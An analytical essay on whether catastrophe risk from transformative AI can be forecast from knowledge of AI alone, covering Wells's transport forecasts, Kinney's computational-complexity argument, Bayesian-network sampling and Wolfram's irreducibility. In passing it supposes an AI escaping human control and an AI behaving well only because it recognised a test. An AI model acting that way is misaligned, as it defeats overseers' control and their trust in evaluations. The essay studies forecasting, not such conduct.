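# Can the risk from transformative AI be forecast from knowledge of AI alone?

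## What is being forecast, and from what

Some forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) concern a test score next year, while others concern the whole of civilisation, such as whether AI will bring lasting prosperity or an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse or loss of prospects from which humanity never recovers. These broader forecasts usually concern transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Many of them are single-technology forecasts, meaning claims about a civilisation-wide outcome that rest mainly on knowledge of one technology. Their evidence is mostly about AI itself, such as how fast systems improve, what goals they pursue and how well their developers can control them. Informed people disagree sharply about what this evidence supports. One group of forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe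 by 2100 at 0.12%, and another put it at 20%.

Suppose someone knew everything about AI systems, including those nobody has built yet, but knew no more than an ordinary newspaper reader about politics, economics and other technologies. They could justifiably say a great deal about what AI systems will be able to do. Whether they could say much about civilisation in 2100 depends on how well they could predict the effects of those abilities from the same knowledge.

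### From a technology to a civilisation

Four links connect a technology to an outcome for a whole society: what the technology can do, how people use it, how society and other technologies respond, and what results. The car is a convenient example because Wells (1902) tried the forecast in advance. He began *Anticipations*, his picture of the twentieth century, with land transport, and his reason for doing so is still the best one for forecasting from one technology. He reasoned that a great deal else depended on transport, while its own development was "comparatively independent" of the other great movements of the time.

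He predicted capability well, taking it for granted that a light, quiet engine would soon exist and that a motor carriage would cover three hundred miles in a day. He also predicted use well, expecting heavy trucks, private cars and motor buses. But he could already see from the railways that speed alone does not determine use. Railways and steamships at first served long-distance trade, which drew people into the great cities and crowded most of them within about four miles of the centre. People began to move out again only when companies used the same machinery to run suburban lines.

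How people would respond was harder to forecast. Wells expected bus companies to win the right to build private roads for fast motor traffic, with separated directions and bridges at junctions. Roads much like that now exist, but governments built most of them, and in the United States public highway money and cheap government-backed mortgages did much to shape where people drove. He also thought flying was unlikely ever to change transport seriously, so he missed the other technology that mattered most to his subject.

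Wells argued that cities would spread out, and they did. He reasoned that people will spend about an hour travelling each way to work, so the radius of a city is roughly the distance they can cover in that time: four miles on foot, perhaps eight with horses, and thirty with a train or motor that averages thirty miles an hour. Area grows with the square of the radius, so moving from walking to motors multiplies the available ground about fifty-six times. Someone who knew everything about motors could have supplied the speed in this calculation, but could not have derived the spread-out city without also knowing how long people will travel to work.

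Later writers used the car as an example of the limits of foresight. *Predicting traffic jams, drive-in theaters, and the sexual revolution* (O'Toole, 2025) traces several versions of this point. Isaac Asimov wrote in 1953 that in 1880 it was easy to predict the automobile but very hard to predict a traffic problem. Robert Heinlein wrote in 1966 that he knew of no author who had foreseen how the car would change courtship. Asimov's example is slightly unfair to Wells, who had already complained that every new street cut through London created fresh whirlpools of traffic. But Wells meant mostly horse-drawn traffic, and he expected regulation and moving platforms to relieve it.

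*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models drafted under human direction, treats capability, deployment and the transformation of society as separate forecasting targets. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Wording probably accounts for some of that 69-year gap, since different framings of a single question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. Even so, the respondents evidently did not expect machines to take over all work as soon as they were capable of it.

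An economic model shows what the difference can amount to. In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), AI capability grows exponentially, while the share of automatable tasks that firms really automate follows an S-shaped curve. In its standard form the curve is

d(t) = D / (1 + e^(−κ(t − t₀)))

where D is the ceiling on adoption, t₀ the midpoint of the process and κ the speed at which adoption spreads. Going from a tenth of the ceiling to nine-tenths takes about 4.4/κ years. That is 22 years if κ is 0.2 a year, and a little over four if κ is 1. Better and cheaper AI would presumably raise κ, but κ also depends on liability rules, quality checks and the time organisations need to rearrange their work. Nobody can read those off the AI system.

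An existential outcome requires even more steps. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe one route: a hazard has serious effects in the world, the effects spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and then preservation or recovery fails too. They insist that each step needs its own argument and that evidence for one does not carry over to the rest. Most of the steps concern hospitals, governments, food supplies and scattered populations at least as much as AI.

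A serious reply to this argument is that AI systems might carry out research and take part in the decisions that make up society's response, whereas cars do not plan roads or draft mortgage law. If AI systems became capable enough, knowing everything about them would include knowing a good deal about the two middle links, use and response, so a forecast would need less separate information about those links. How much less is probably the deepest disagreement between people who accept single-technology forecasts about AI and people who reject them.

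### Three meanings of "feasible"

People who ask whether such a forecast is feasible may be asking any of three things. The first is whether anyone can compute the forecast with the time and machines available, given a model and all its inputs. The second is whether anyone can obtain those inputs. The third is whether anyone can test the forecast before it matters, to learn how far to trust it.

A forecast needs a calculation that can be done and inputs that can be known, and it can have one without the other. Wells could easily calculate the radius of his future city, and he could observe the hour's journey he used as an input. But nobody in 1902 knew who would pay for the roads. A proof that a problem takes too long to compute doesn't show whether anyone could supply its inputs, and excellent data about present AI systems will not make an intractable calculation tractable.

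A forecast about chess came close to satisfying all three demands. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes how the textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards and extended the line. In 1995 they correctly predicted that a program would overtake the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They had an agreed measure and thirty years of data, and they got their answer within two years. Most forecasts of general machine intelligence have gone badly by comparison, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that the lack of any such measure may be the reason. The chess forecast also covered only the first link, because it predicted what a program could do and not what would become of chess.

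Forecasts of existential catastrophe are very hard to test, because the result would come too late for anyone to learn from it. Sarma and colleagues find that even forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive lack a body of resolved cases for checking calibration, meaning whether events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Forecasters can instead test predictions about intermediate steps. But a good record of predicting next year's capabilities supports a claim about 2100 only if the links between those capabilities and the later outcome hold, and that record doesn't test those links.

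### Coarse, detailed and conditional forecasts

A coarse forecast concerns a broad feature of the outcome, such as its end state, and leaves the details and the path open. Wells's forecast that fast motor traffic would get its own roads and cities would spread was coarse. He also made detailed forecasts, which were less accurate. He expected the special roads to run to thousands of miles in America, Germany and elsewhere by 1910. He thought it fairly safe to say that Berlin and St Petersburg would grow well past twenty million people, and he said Chicago would probably reach forty million, but none of the three came close.

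Coarse forecasts can also fail, as Wells's dismissal of flying did, and it was as coarse as anything in the book. A coarse forecast needs a reason to expect many different paths to lead to the same outcome. For the spread of cities, that reason was the daily hour of travel. Wells had earlier made a forecast about cities without such a reason. London had grown sevenfold in a century, so he multiplied its population by seven again and imagined the people packed into colossal tenements. He gave up that picture when he asked what had made cities grow.

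A conditional forecast applies only if a stated assumption comes true. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, for example, forecasts that the economy will contract if AI capability grows fast enough, institutions adapt slowly enough and governments redistribute too little, by an amount that depends on how quickly policy responds. Our imaginary expert could make many such forecasts by treating everything outside AI as an assumption. Combining them into a single probability, however, requires a judgement about those assumptions. Suppose the expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% if institutions adapt slowly and 2% if they adapt quickly. The overall chance could then be anything from 2% to 30%, depending entirely on how likely the expert thinks institutions are to adapt quickly.

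Conditional forecasts also have a practical use. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official can learn very little from a 20% forecast alone about whether a given policy would change that figure, and they recommend asking how the forecast changes under different choices.

This report focuses mainly on two outcomes. The first is sudden catastrophe, an existential catastrophe that happens as one abrupt event, for example when a very capable AI system escapes human control and acts against human survival. Society would have little time to respond, so people who forecast it tend to base their forecasts mostly on AI capability.

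Slow decline is harm or loss of human control that builds up over years through many changes, none catastrophic alone. Weakened institutions may eventually fail under a modest shock, or people may hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this "accumulative" risk and formally contrasts it with "decisive" risk.

### When there is no record to count

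Forecasters without a good model often use history instead. They choose a reference class, the set of past cases they treat as similar to the present one, and look up the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred within that class. Insurers do this with young drivers. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no historical data on existential risk from AI and no standard method of estimating it, so each published figure reflects someone's own judgement of the separate factors.

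The choice of reference class can determine almost the entire estimate. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if an event has not occurred in n trials, the chance that it occurs in the next is 1/(n + 2). Comparing transformative AI with ten earlier society-changing technologies, none of which ended civilisation, gives about 8%, while comparing it with a thousand assorted inventions gives 0.1%. The history is the same in both cases, and it doesn't settle which list AI belongs on. Any such list is also biased, because if a technology had destroyed civilisation, nobody would be left to record it.

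Our inability to predict an AI catastrophe does not make one improbable. Calling it improbable is a claim about the event, not about the forecaster's knowledge, and needs its own support. Someone who cannot see into an urn has no grounds for saying that it holds few black balls, or many. But someone who shows that a catastrophe needs several unlikely steps has given a real reason for a low number. Military planners routinely work under this kind of uncertainty. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a conflict over Taiwan, which they think calls for full planning even if its likelihood seems low.

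*Life Before Earth* (2013), by the biologists Sharov and Gordon, is mostly about the age of life, but it also discusses the "technological singularity", the supposed moment when machine intelligence emerges and perhaps replaces humans. Sharov and Gordon argue that predictions of the singularity are "flawed if based on trends within a single technology", in this case computer speed. Loans and stock markets steer resources towards whichever industry is holding back growth, so that industry improves very fast for a while, but further gains matter less once it stops being the bottleneck. They therefore prefer measures that do not depend on one technology, such as scientific publications, which doubled about every 15 years between 1900 and 1960, and patents, which double about every 25. They estimate that civilisation's "functional complexity" doubles every 15 to 25 years, while the leading technologies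 double in about one. At those rates, the leading technologies would grow about a millionfold in twenty years, while functional complexity would roughly double.

The argument about bottlenecks is good, and it counts against predicting the fate of humanity directly from a computing trend. Their application of it has held up less well. They thought computing had become a cheap commodity whose further progress would be less revolutionary than before, but forecasters now build whole models of AI timelines on the computing capacity used in training. Their own forecast, a steady doubling time of about twenty years with no singularity in sight, is also an extrapolation, though of a broader quantity. Their claim that machines pose no danger until they can fully reproduce themselves also depends on the claim that humans control the resources and would not let technical agents take over. This second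 claim is a forecast about how society will respond, and the publication counts and patents provide no evidence about it.

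## The argument that catastrophe risk is too hard to compute

Suppose the expert who knows everything about AI also had a complete theory of how AI, governments, economies and other technologies affect one another. The expert would still have to work out what the theory implies about catastrophe, which might take longer than anyone has. In *Longtermism and Computational Complexity*, Kinney (2022) takes this as a reason to distrust most claims about extinction from AI. Kinney, who now teaches philosophy at Washington University in St. Louis, published the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. It doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal, and most of the replies are comments under the essay.

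Kinney argues against longtermism, the view that protecting the people of the far future is one of our most important moral tasks. Many longtermists belong to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and many of them put preventing human extinction first. Kinney agrees that future people matter, but he doubts we can work out which distant catastrophes are possible. He argues that without this knowledge, we often cannot use longtermism to decide what to do.

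### Kinney's premises

The argument starts from three claims:

1. If an event might happen and would be bad enough, we ought to take costly steps now to make it less likely.
2. If an event will not happen, we ought not to take such steps, however bad it would be.
3. There may be no efficient method that takes a theory of the world and a terrible event and works out whether the theory allows the event to happen.

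Together they imply that there may be no efficient method for deciding which catastrophes deserve our money.

Kinney's claim about events that will not happen is too strong as worded. Most houses never burn down, but their owners are right to insure them because nobody knows in advance which ones will burn. His own example, Venus leaving its orbit and hitting the Earth, is different because we already know it will not happen. His formal version is better because it rules out spending only on events to which the people deciding assign probability zero. The argument then depends on whether they can tell zero from a very small probability.

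Kinney represents those beliefs as a belief network, which is a set of propositions joined by arrows, with probabilities for each proposition given the ones that point to it. *9.7 Stochastic Simulation*, a section of a textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, uses a network of six propositions about a building: someone has tampered with the alarm, there is a fire, the alarm sounds, there is smoke, people leave, and someone reports them leaving. One arrow runs from fire to smoke. The probability of fire is 1%, and the probability of smoke is 90% if there is a fire and 1% if there isn't.

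Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, gives the rule for calculating with such a network. Take any complete description of the situation, with every proposition marked true or false. Its probability is the product of each proposition's probability given its "parents", the propositions that point to it:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

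We can find the probability of smoke by listing every complete description as a row in a table and adding up the probabilities of the rows in which smoke is true. Six propositions give 2⁶ = 64 rows, and each further proposition doubles the number.

### What NP-hard means

Computer scientists judge a method by how fast its running time grows as the input gets bigger. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some method can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. Kinney compares this with reading. If a 400-page book takes ten hours, an 800-page book might take twenty or thirty, but not a thousand.

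The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which anyone can check a "yes" quickly, given the right hint. One such problem is whether some of the numbers in a list, such as −7, −3, 2, 5 and 9, add up to zero. Someone given the hint "−7, 2 and 5" can check it by adding the three numbers. No known method for finding such a group is always fast when the list is long.

An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for one NP-hard problem would give a fast method for all of NP. Most experts believe that no such method exists, meaning that P and NP are different classes, but nobody has proved it. Kinney's conclusion therefore holds only if P and NP differ, as he says.

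The theorem he relies on comes from Cooper (1990), *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks*. Cooper proved that deciding whether a given proposition in a given belief network has a probability above zero is NP-hard.

### A network made of coins

The proof turns logical puzzles into networks. The lecture slides *Stochastic inference in BNs* show a small example with four fair coins, three conditions on how they land, and a last node that is true when all three conditions hold. Suppose instead that there are three coins, A, B and C, and the conditions are that A or B lands heads, that A lands tails or C lands heads, and that B or C lands tails.

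| A | B | C | A or B heads | A tails or C heads | B or C tails | Last node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | heads | yes | yes | no | false |
| heads | heads | tails | yes | no | yes | false |
| heads | tails | heads | yes | yes | yes | **true** |
| heads | tails | tails | yes | no | yes | false |
| tails | heads | heads | yes | yes | no | false |
| tails | heads | tails | yes | yes | yes | **true** |
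| tails | tails | heads | no | yes | yes | false |
| tails | tails | tails | no | yes | yes | false |

Each row has a probability of one in eight, and two rows make the last node true, so its probability is 2/8, or 25%. Suppose there are two more conditions: that A lands tails or B lands heads, and that A or C lands heads. Each of the two rows that met the first three conditions fails one of the new ones, so the probability of the last node falls to zero, even though each of the five conditions on its own holds in six of the eight rows.

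The last node has a positive probability exactly when some row satisfies all the conditions. A method that always answered Cooper's question quickly could therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, and computer scientists already knew that these puzzles are NP-hard. With three coins, we can read the answer off the table. With 300 coins, the table would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Good programs solve many large puzzles by ruling out whole blocks of rows at once, but nobody has found a method that is fast for all of them.

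### From coins to extinction

The last node could just as well stand for human extinction. Kinney adds a premise to rule out a reply that a defender of longtermism might make, that catastrophes always sit in the easy parts of a network. He asks us to imagine a spreadsheet that lists numbered propositions and all their probabilities but not their meanings. Nobody could tell from it which propositions would be terrible if true. A terrible proposition can therefore turn up anywhere in a network, and deciding whether it has a positive probability is as hard as deciding this for any other proposition.

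Kinney thinks this casts more doubt on some catastrophes than on others. Climate scientists have many models that fit the data and that computers can run, and these models consistently show that extremely harmful climate change is possible. Nuclear weapons already exist, and there are models of what they would do in a war. He finds nothing comparable for AI. As an example of the evidence people offer instead, he cites the philosopher Toby Ord's use of a 2016 survey of more than 300 machine-learning researchers. On average, they gave a 50% chance that by 2061 AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Kinney replies that even a leading researcher could not compute whether such a system is possible from a theory of how intelligence works.

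He anticipates the objection that we need answers only for a few propositions, such as nuclear war or extinction by AI, and only in networks that our best science supports. He replies that science does worst with things of middling size, larger than particles and smaller than stars, so we cannot yet say which networks about AI it supports. This seems too sweeping, since the climate is also of middling size. The reply also addresses only which network the evidence supports. Once someone has settled on a particular network, the theorem about all networks does not show that this one is hard to compute.

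Another objection is that an event with probability zero can still happen. If a bus is equally likely to arrive at any instant between three and four o'clock, the probability that it arrives at exactly half past three is zero, but it could arrive then. Kinney finds the point interesting and replies that nobody has a theory of which zero-probability events are worth acting to prevent. A forecaster can ignore this puzzle because "extinction by 2100" covers a vast range of possible events, not a single instant.

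### Thresholds

Kinney argues in his Proposition 7 that deciding whether the probability of a catastrophe exceeds a threshold is NP-hard for any threshold between zero and one half, as is telling a zero probability from a tiny one. The result matters because a threshold may be all we need when choosing precautions. Suppose the worst possible catastrophe would do 10¹⁵ dollars of damage and the cheapest useful precaution costs a million dollars. Then a precaution can be worth taking only if the probability of the catastrophe is above one in a billion, and we need to know only whether it is.

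Kinney's proof appears to fail. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* (Shimony 1994) shows that it is NP-hard to find the most probable row of a network. Kinney uses a yes-or-no version of this problem, which asks whether any row has a probability above a given level. He argues that a fast way to tell whether a proposition's probability exceeds a threshold would also solve this version quickly. He reasons that either the proposition or its negation must exceed the threshold, and that some row must therefore exceed a certain lower level. But we know both without computing anything. Two probabilities that add up to one cannot both be below a half, and some row always has at least the average probability, 1/2ⁿ for a network of n propositions. The argument therefore settles the yes-or-no question only at levels so low that the answer is "yes" for every network.

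The proposition itself is true, however, and the coins provide a short proof. Call the threshold e. Add a separate coin that lands heads with probability e, and make the last node true if either the puzzle's conditions all hold or this coin lands heads. If the conditions all hold with probability q, the last node is true with probability

e + (1 − e)q

This exceeds e exactly when q is above zero, so a fast method for thresholds would again solve every puzzle.

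In the repaired proof, the probabilities that are hard to tell apart may differ by too little to affect any decision. With 300 coins and a single row that works, q is about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹. If the threshold is 1%, the hard question is then whether the probability is exactly 1% or very slightly more.

### Would the argument rule out ordinary forecasts?

Several commenters objected that if the general difficulty of computing probabilities makes forecasts of AI catastrophe worthless, it should also make election forecasts worthless, along with the claim that a charity's malaria nets will save lives. Kinney recommends returning to causes like malaria nets, and he uses Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. One commenter pointed out that the full consequences of saving the child are as hard to compute as those of any other act.

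Kinney answered that we should be sceptical of a prediction when the event has never happened before and nobody has a well-worked-out model of what would produce it, which is more often true of long-range predictions. That rule is sensible, but Cooper's theorem doesn't support it, because the theorem does not distinguish between new events and familiar ones, or between next year and the year 2100.

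Cooper's theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out a method that is fast on the one network a forecaster needs. *9.4 Probabilistic Inference*, another section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, makes the same qualification and adds that exact methods can do much better on networks without too many connections. A chain of 300 propositions, each depending only on the one before, has as many rows as the 300 coins, but we can find the probability of the last proposition in 299 short steps by carrying the probability forward along the chain. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI has only six premises, so a network for it has 64 rows, and combining the premises' probabilities takes five multiplications.

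One commenter went further and argued that forecasters cannot be using networks that are too hard to compute, since they arrive at numbers. Whatever they use must be tractable, so we should ask whether it predicts well. Kinney replied that people may sometimes manage hard inferences in familiar settings, as a tennis player does when returning a serve. He also suggested that someone who calls an event possible may unknowingly be contradicting their other beliefs. That is surely true of everybody, so it is a reason for modesty about all our probabilities, including those we use when insuring a house.

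In another exchange, a commenter noted that an election can turn out in endlessly many ways if we count every detail, but we sensibly sort them into a win for one candidate or the other and give both some probability. We can also sort all possible futures into two groups by whether AI causes extinction before 2100. Kinney objected that one of two groups can have probability zero. For example, if we toss a fair coin forever, the chance of getting only finitely many heads is zero. He added that we understand how votes produce a winner but have no such understanding of advanced AI.

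His coin example is correct, but it depends on our knowing the process completely. We know so little about advanced AI that we could hardly justify a probability of exactly zero. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI cannot cause human extinction, and a 10% chance that it will if it can. Their overall probability of extinction from AI is 5%. Kinney replied to this kind of argument that the combined probability might be inconsistent with the person's other beliefs. That is true, but a confident zero might be inconsistent with them too.

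### Estimating by random runs

Forecasters rarely need exact probabilities and can approximate them with a simple method. In each run of the network about the building, a computer first sets at random whether there is tampering and whether there is a fire, using their probabilities. It then sets whether the alarm sounds, given those two results, and continues along the arrows until every proposition has a value. The share of runs in which a proposition is true is an estimate of its probability.

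A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of runs needed. To keep the error within ε, except in a fraction δ of cases, it is enough to have

n > ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The formula gives 18,445 runs for an error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the network. Each run takes proportionally longer in a larger network. With 10,000 propositions, the runs take about 184 million random choices in total, which a laptop can make within minutes.

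For the 300-coin puzzle, this method will usually give an estimate close to zero without showing whether the true probability is exactly zero. Such an estimate is enough for most purposes. A few hundred runs would be enough to distinguish between the two groups of forecasters' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, which were 0.12% and 20%. Estimating the lower figure to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 7.4 million runs, which is still easy for a small network.

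Kinney accepts that random runs work in this setting but says that high accuracy takes a lot of computing time, because halving the error takes four times as many runs. He calculates that if an estimate accurate to five percentage points takes one minute, an estimate accurate to a hundredth of a percentage point takes about 174 days. The ratio is right, but as a commenter noticed, the one-minute starting figure is arbitrary. At the confidence level Kinney uses, the five-point estimate needs about 2,000 runs. A present-day computer can do those in about a thousandth of a second for a network of six propositions, so the more accurate estimate would take about four minutes.

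Very small probabilities are harder to estimate. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs about once in a billion runs, so estimating that probability to within, for example, a tenth of its value takes many billions of runs. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, point out that the number of runs needed for this kind of accuracy is finite only if the probability is above zero, and determining whether it is above zero is Cooper's problem again.

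The textbook section on simulation uses the fire to illustrate a partial remedy. The computer makes a fire break out in half of the runs rather than 1%, then counts each run with a fire as 0.02 of a run and each run without one as 1.98 runs. The estimates remain correct on average, and the simulation produces many more fires. This works well when the modeller knows which unlikely steps lead to the event, but poorly when nobody thought of the dangerous path.

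### Learning from evidence

Random runs also become much less reliable when we account for something we have observed. Suppose we see smoke, but nobody has reported people leaving the building, and we want to know whether someone tampered with the alarm. The obvious method is to discard every run that doesn't match these observations. Smoke without a report has a probability of 1.28%, so only about 13 runs in a thousand match, and getting 18,445 usable runs takes about 1.4 million. With twenty independent observations, each with a probability of 50%, only about one run in a million matches, and getting the same number of usable runs takes roughly 19 billion.

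Chavez and Cooper (1990), in *A Randomized Approximation Analysis of Logic Sampling*, found that the number of runs this method requires depends largely on the probability of the evidence. Detailed evidence is nearly always improbable because things could have gone differently in so many ways.

Better methods throw away fewer runs, but none is fast in every case unless P = NP. Dagum and Luby (1997) state in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* that even a rough approximation is NP-hard with a single piece of evidence if the network may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to zero.

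To see why, suppose we add 310 coins to the earlier 300 and make the last node true if either the puzzle's conditions all hold or the added coins all land heads. We then learn that the last node is true. If no row satisfies the puzzle, the added coins must all have landed heads, so the probability that they did is 1. If even one row satisfies it, that row is about a thousand times more probable than 310 heads, so the probability that the added coins all landed heads is below 0.1%. The difference between the two cases was too small to matter before we had the evidence, but now it covers almost the whole range from 0 to 1. We could therefore tell whether the puzzle has a solution even from an estimate that is off by as much as 0.49.

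In the same paper, Dagum and Luby also describe a method useful to forecasters. As Huggins explains, it is efficient for networks in which no proposition's probability changes by too large a factor when its parents change. The coin puzzle depends on conditions that are certainly true or false once the coins have landed, but forecasters rarely claim such certainty about politics or AI. They usually give probabilities like 20% or 70%.

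Kinney objects that this method assumes that every combination of events has some positive probability, which is the point in dispute. In the comments, though, he says his opponents' best option is to make that assumption, limit how bad an event can be and how much prevention can cost, and hope that simulations give accurate enough answers. Careful forecasters already do something fairly close to this.

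Much of what a forecaster knows is also easy to use, because it describes the starting conditions. Anyone who knows how much computing power AI companies have today can enter the figure and run the network forward. Evidence is harder to use when it is an effect of something the forecaster can't observe. If an AI system behaves well in testing, for example, it may be trustworthy or it may have recognised the test, and the forecaster has to reason backwards from behaviour to cause.

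### Comparing actions

*everybody wants to rule the future*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, builds on Kinney's essay and argues for a stronger claim, that even with perfect probabilities for every possible future, we could not decide in general which of two interventions is better. The post models the decision-maker as someone who acts repeatedly and indefinitely while seeing only part of the world. Computer scientists have proved that for problems of this kind, no algorithm, however long it runs, can always determine whether some plan achieves more than a given value.

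The post then extends that result to comparing interventions. It considers a case where one choice leads into such a problem and the other leads to a safe state that gives a fixed reward forever. Anyone who could always tell which choice is better could also tell whether the problem is worth more than the fixed reward, which the earlier result rules out.

A commenter suggested that the difficulty goes away if the dangerous period is short and the world settles down afterwards. The post's author replied that we cannot fix the end of the period in advance, because it lasts until someone has made AI safe. Stopping the calculation after ten years would not help either, since we would have to judge how good the world is at that point, which is just as hard.

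This may be a fair reply to someone who wants to prove that one policy is best forever. But a forecast of whether a catastrophe happens before 2100 has a fixed end date and does not require valuing the world that remains. The same commenter objected that the results would apply to almost any attempt to justify an action by its expected consequences. The author did not know how to answer this, but still thought distributing malaria nets was a wonderful idea.

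### Models and their inputs

Kinney advises effective altruists to spend less on forecasting and more on building explicit models that people can compute and compare with data, as climate scientists do. When someone says we should pay heavily to prevent a possible catastrophe, he thinks we should first ask to see such a model. His advice is sound, though the theorem adds little to it, because an explicit model lets other people find the assumption they disagree with, which they can't do with a bare number.

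However, his comparison with climate change is not quite like for like. Climate models predict temperatures, rainfall and sea levels. Whether warming would bring down civilisation depends on harvests, migration and what governments do, which physics does not predict. A fair comparison would pair climate models with measurements of what AI systems can do, and the collapse of civilisation from warming with its collapse from AI. Forecasting either collapse requires judging how societies would respond.

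In the comments, a critic suggested building a network with few connections, based on people's own probability judgements. Kinney granted that anyone could build such a network with a node for an AI apocalypse and compute it easily, but he did not see how it would justify the resulting probabilities. This objection is about the inputs, so neither a faster computer nor a proof that P equals NP would resolve it, although he suggests that longtermists might do well to look for such a proof.

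This weakness is especially severe in a network about AI alone. Such a network is small enough to compute quickly because it reduces the rest of society to one or two numbers, such as the chance that institutions adapt in time, and those numbers cannot be estimated from knowledge of AI systems.

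## Systems that can be predicted only by running them

A forecaster could build a detailed model that follows people, companies and governments step by step, instead of reducing society to one or two guessed numbers. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued since the early 1980s that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no model can find their exact future without running every step or doing about as much work some other way. This differs from NP-hardness because each step may be very easy, but there is no way to skip any.

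### Rule 30

Wolfram's favourite example is a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells with a fixed rule for producing the next row. In the "elementary" automata, a cell's new colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 elementary rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

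In rule 30, if a cell or its right-hand neighbour is black, the cell takes the opposite colour to its left-hand neighbour. If both are white, it copies its left-hand neighbour. With 1 for black and 0 for white, the rule is

new cell = left XOR (cell OR right)

where XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. From a single black cell, the first four steps are:

| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
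| 0 | 000010000 |
| 1 | 000111000 |
| 2 | 001100100 |
| 3 | 011011110 |
| 4 | 110010001 |

At step 2, for example, the middle cell turns white because both it and its left-hand neighbour were black.

The middle column of Rule 30 begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continues to look like a series of coin tosses. *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about this column: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether black and white cells are equally common in the long run, and whether finding its nth cell always takes at least about n operations. In the first billion steps, the column had not begun to repeat, and it contained 500,025,038 black cells. Erica Jen had proved in 1986 that no two columns can both end up repeating, but nobody knew how to extend her proof to a single column.

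The third question is about irreducibility. Finding the nth cell of rule 30's middle column by running the rule takes about n² cell updates, or a trillion for the millionth cell. Rule 150, which combines all three cells with XOR, has a shortcut. To find a cell right beside its middle column, we write the step number in binary and check whether the number of zeros at the end is odd or even. One million has only twenty binary digits, so this takes very little computation. Rule 30 is the best-known example of a process thought to be irreducible, but when Wolfram announced the prizes, nobody had proved that it has no such shortcut. Nobody had found one either, and Wolfram strongly suspects that none exists.

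### From automata to societies

Wolfram extends the idea to the rest of the world with his Principle of Computational Equivalence. He regards everything that happens as a computation and thinks that almost every process that isn't obviously simple is as sophisticated as any other. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he writes that a person or an AI trying to predict such a process is only doing another computation, no more sophisticated than the first, and so cannot systematically find the outcome in fewer steps. If this applies to a civilisation, nobody could know its exact state in 2100 without in effect working through every year in between.

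This step assumes that societies are computations of the sophisticated kind, which is a conjecture. Mathematicians have proved the corresponding claim for only a few automata. The step also assumes that there is no shortcut to answering the forecaster's question. Wolfram himself says that every irreducible system has infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects that can be predicted with limited effort, and that scientists mostly work on these. Anyone who argues that an AI catastrophe can't be forecast therefore has to show that human survival is not one of these predictable aspects, and neither rule 30 nor the general principle shows that.

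Rule 30 illustrates how little partial knowledge can help with prediction. A cell's colour after n steps depends on 2n + 1 of the starting cells, and flipping the leftmost of them always flips the result. Someone who knew every starting cell except that one could do no better than guess at random. Societies do not always work this way. If they did, complete knowledge of AI would be useless for forecasting without complete knowledge of everything else, and Wells could not have foreseen the spread of cities from little more than the speed of motor vehicles and how long a journey people would tolerate.

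### Simpler rules for blocks of cells

The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld noted in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that people usually want only coarse information about a system, and set out to see whether it could be obtained for irreducible automata. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* describes the full search. They divided the row into blocks of N cells, gave each block a single colour according to some scheme, and looked for a new rule that the blocks obeyed. For every possible starting row, running the original rule for N steps and then colouring the blocks had to give exactly the same result as colouring the blocks first and running the new rule once.

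Rule 146, for example, produces a pattern that looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and coloured a block black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black, so wide black regions shrink steadily from both ends. A small change to the starting row can alter the fine pattern of rule 146 without limit, but if it doesn't change the colour of any block in that row, the forecast for the blocks is still exactly right.

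They found a coarser description of this kind for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with their mirror images and colour-swapped versions. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they had only lacked the computing power, since the number of possible colouring schemes grows extremely fast with the size of the block. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, later used a faster search to look for cases where one elementary rule reduces to another. They found 56 new cases with blocks of five or six cells, but no more with blocks of seven.

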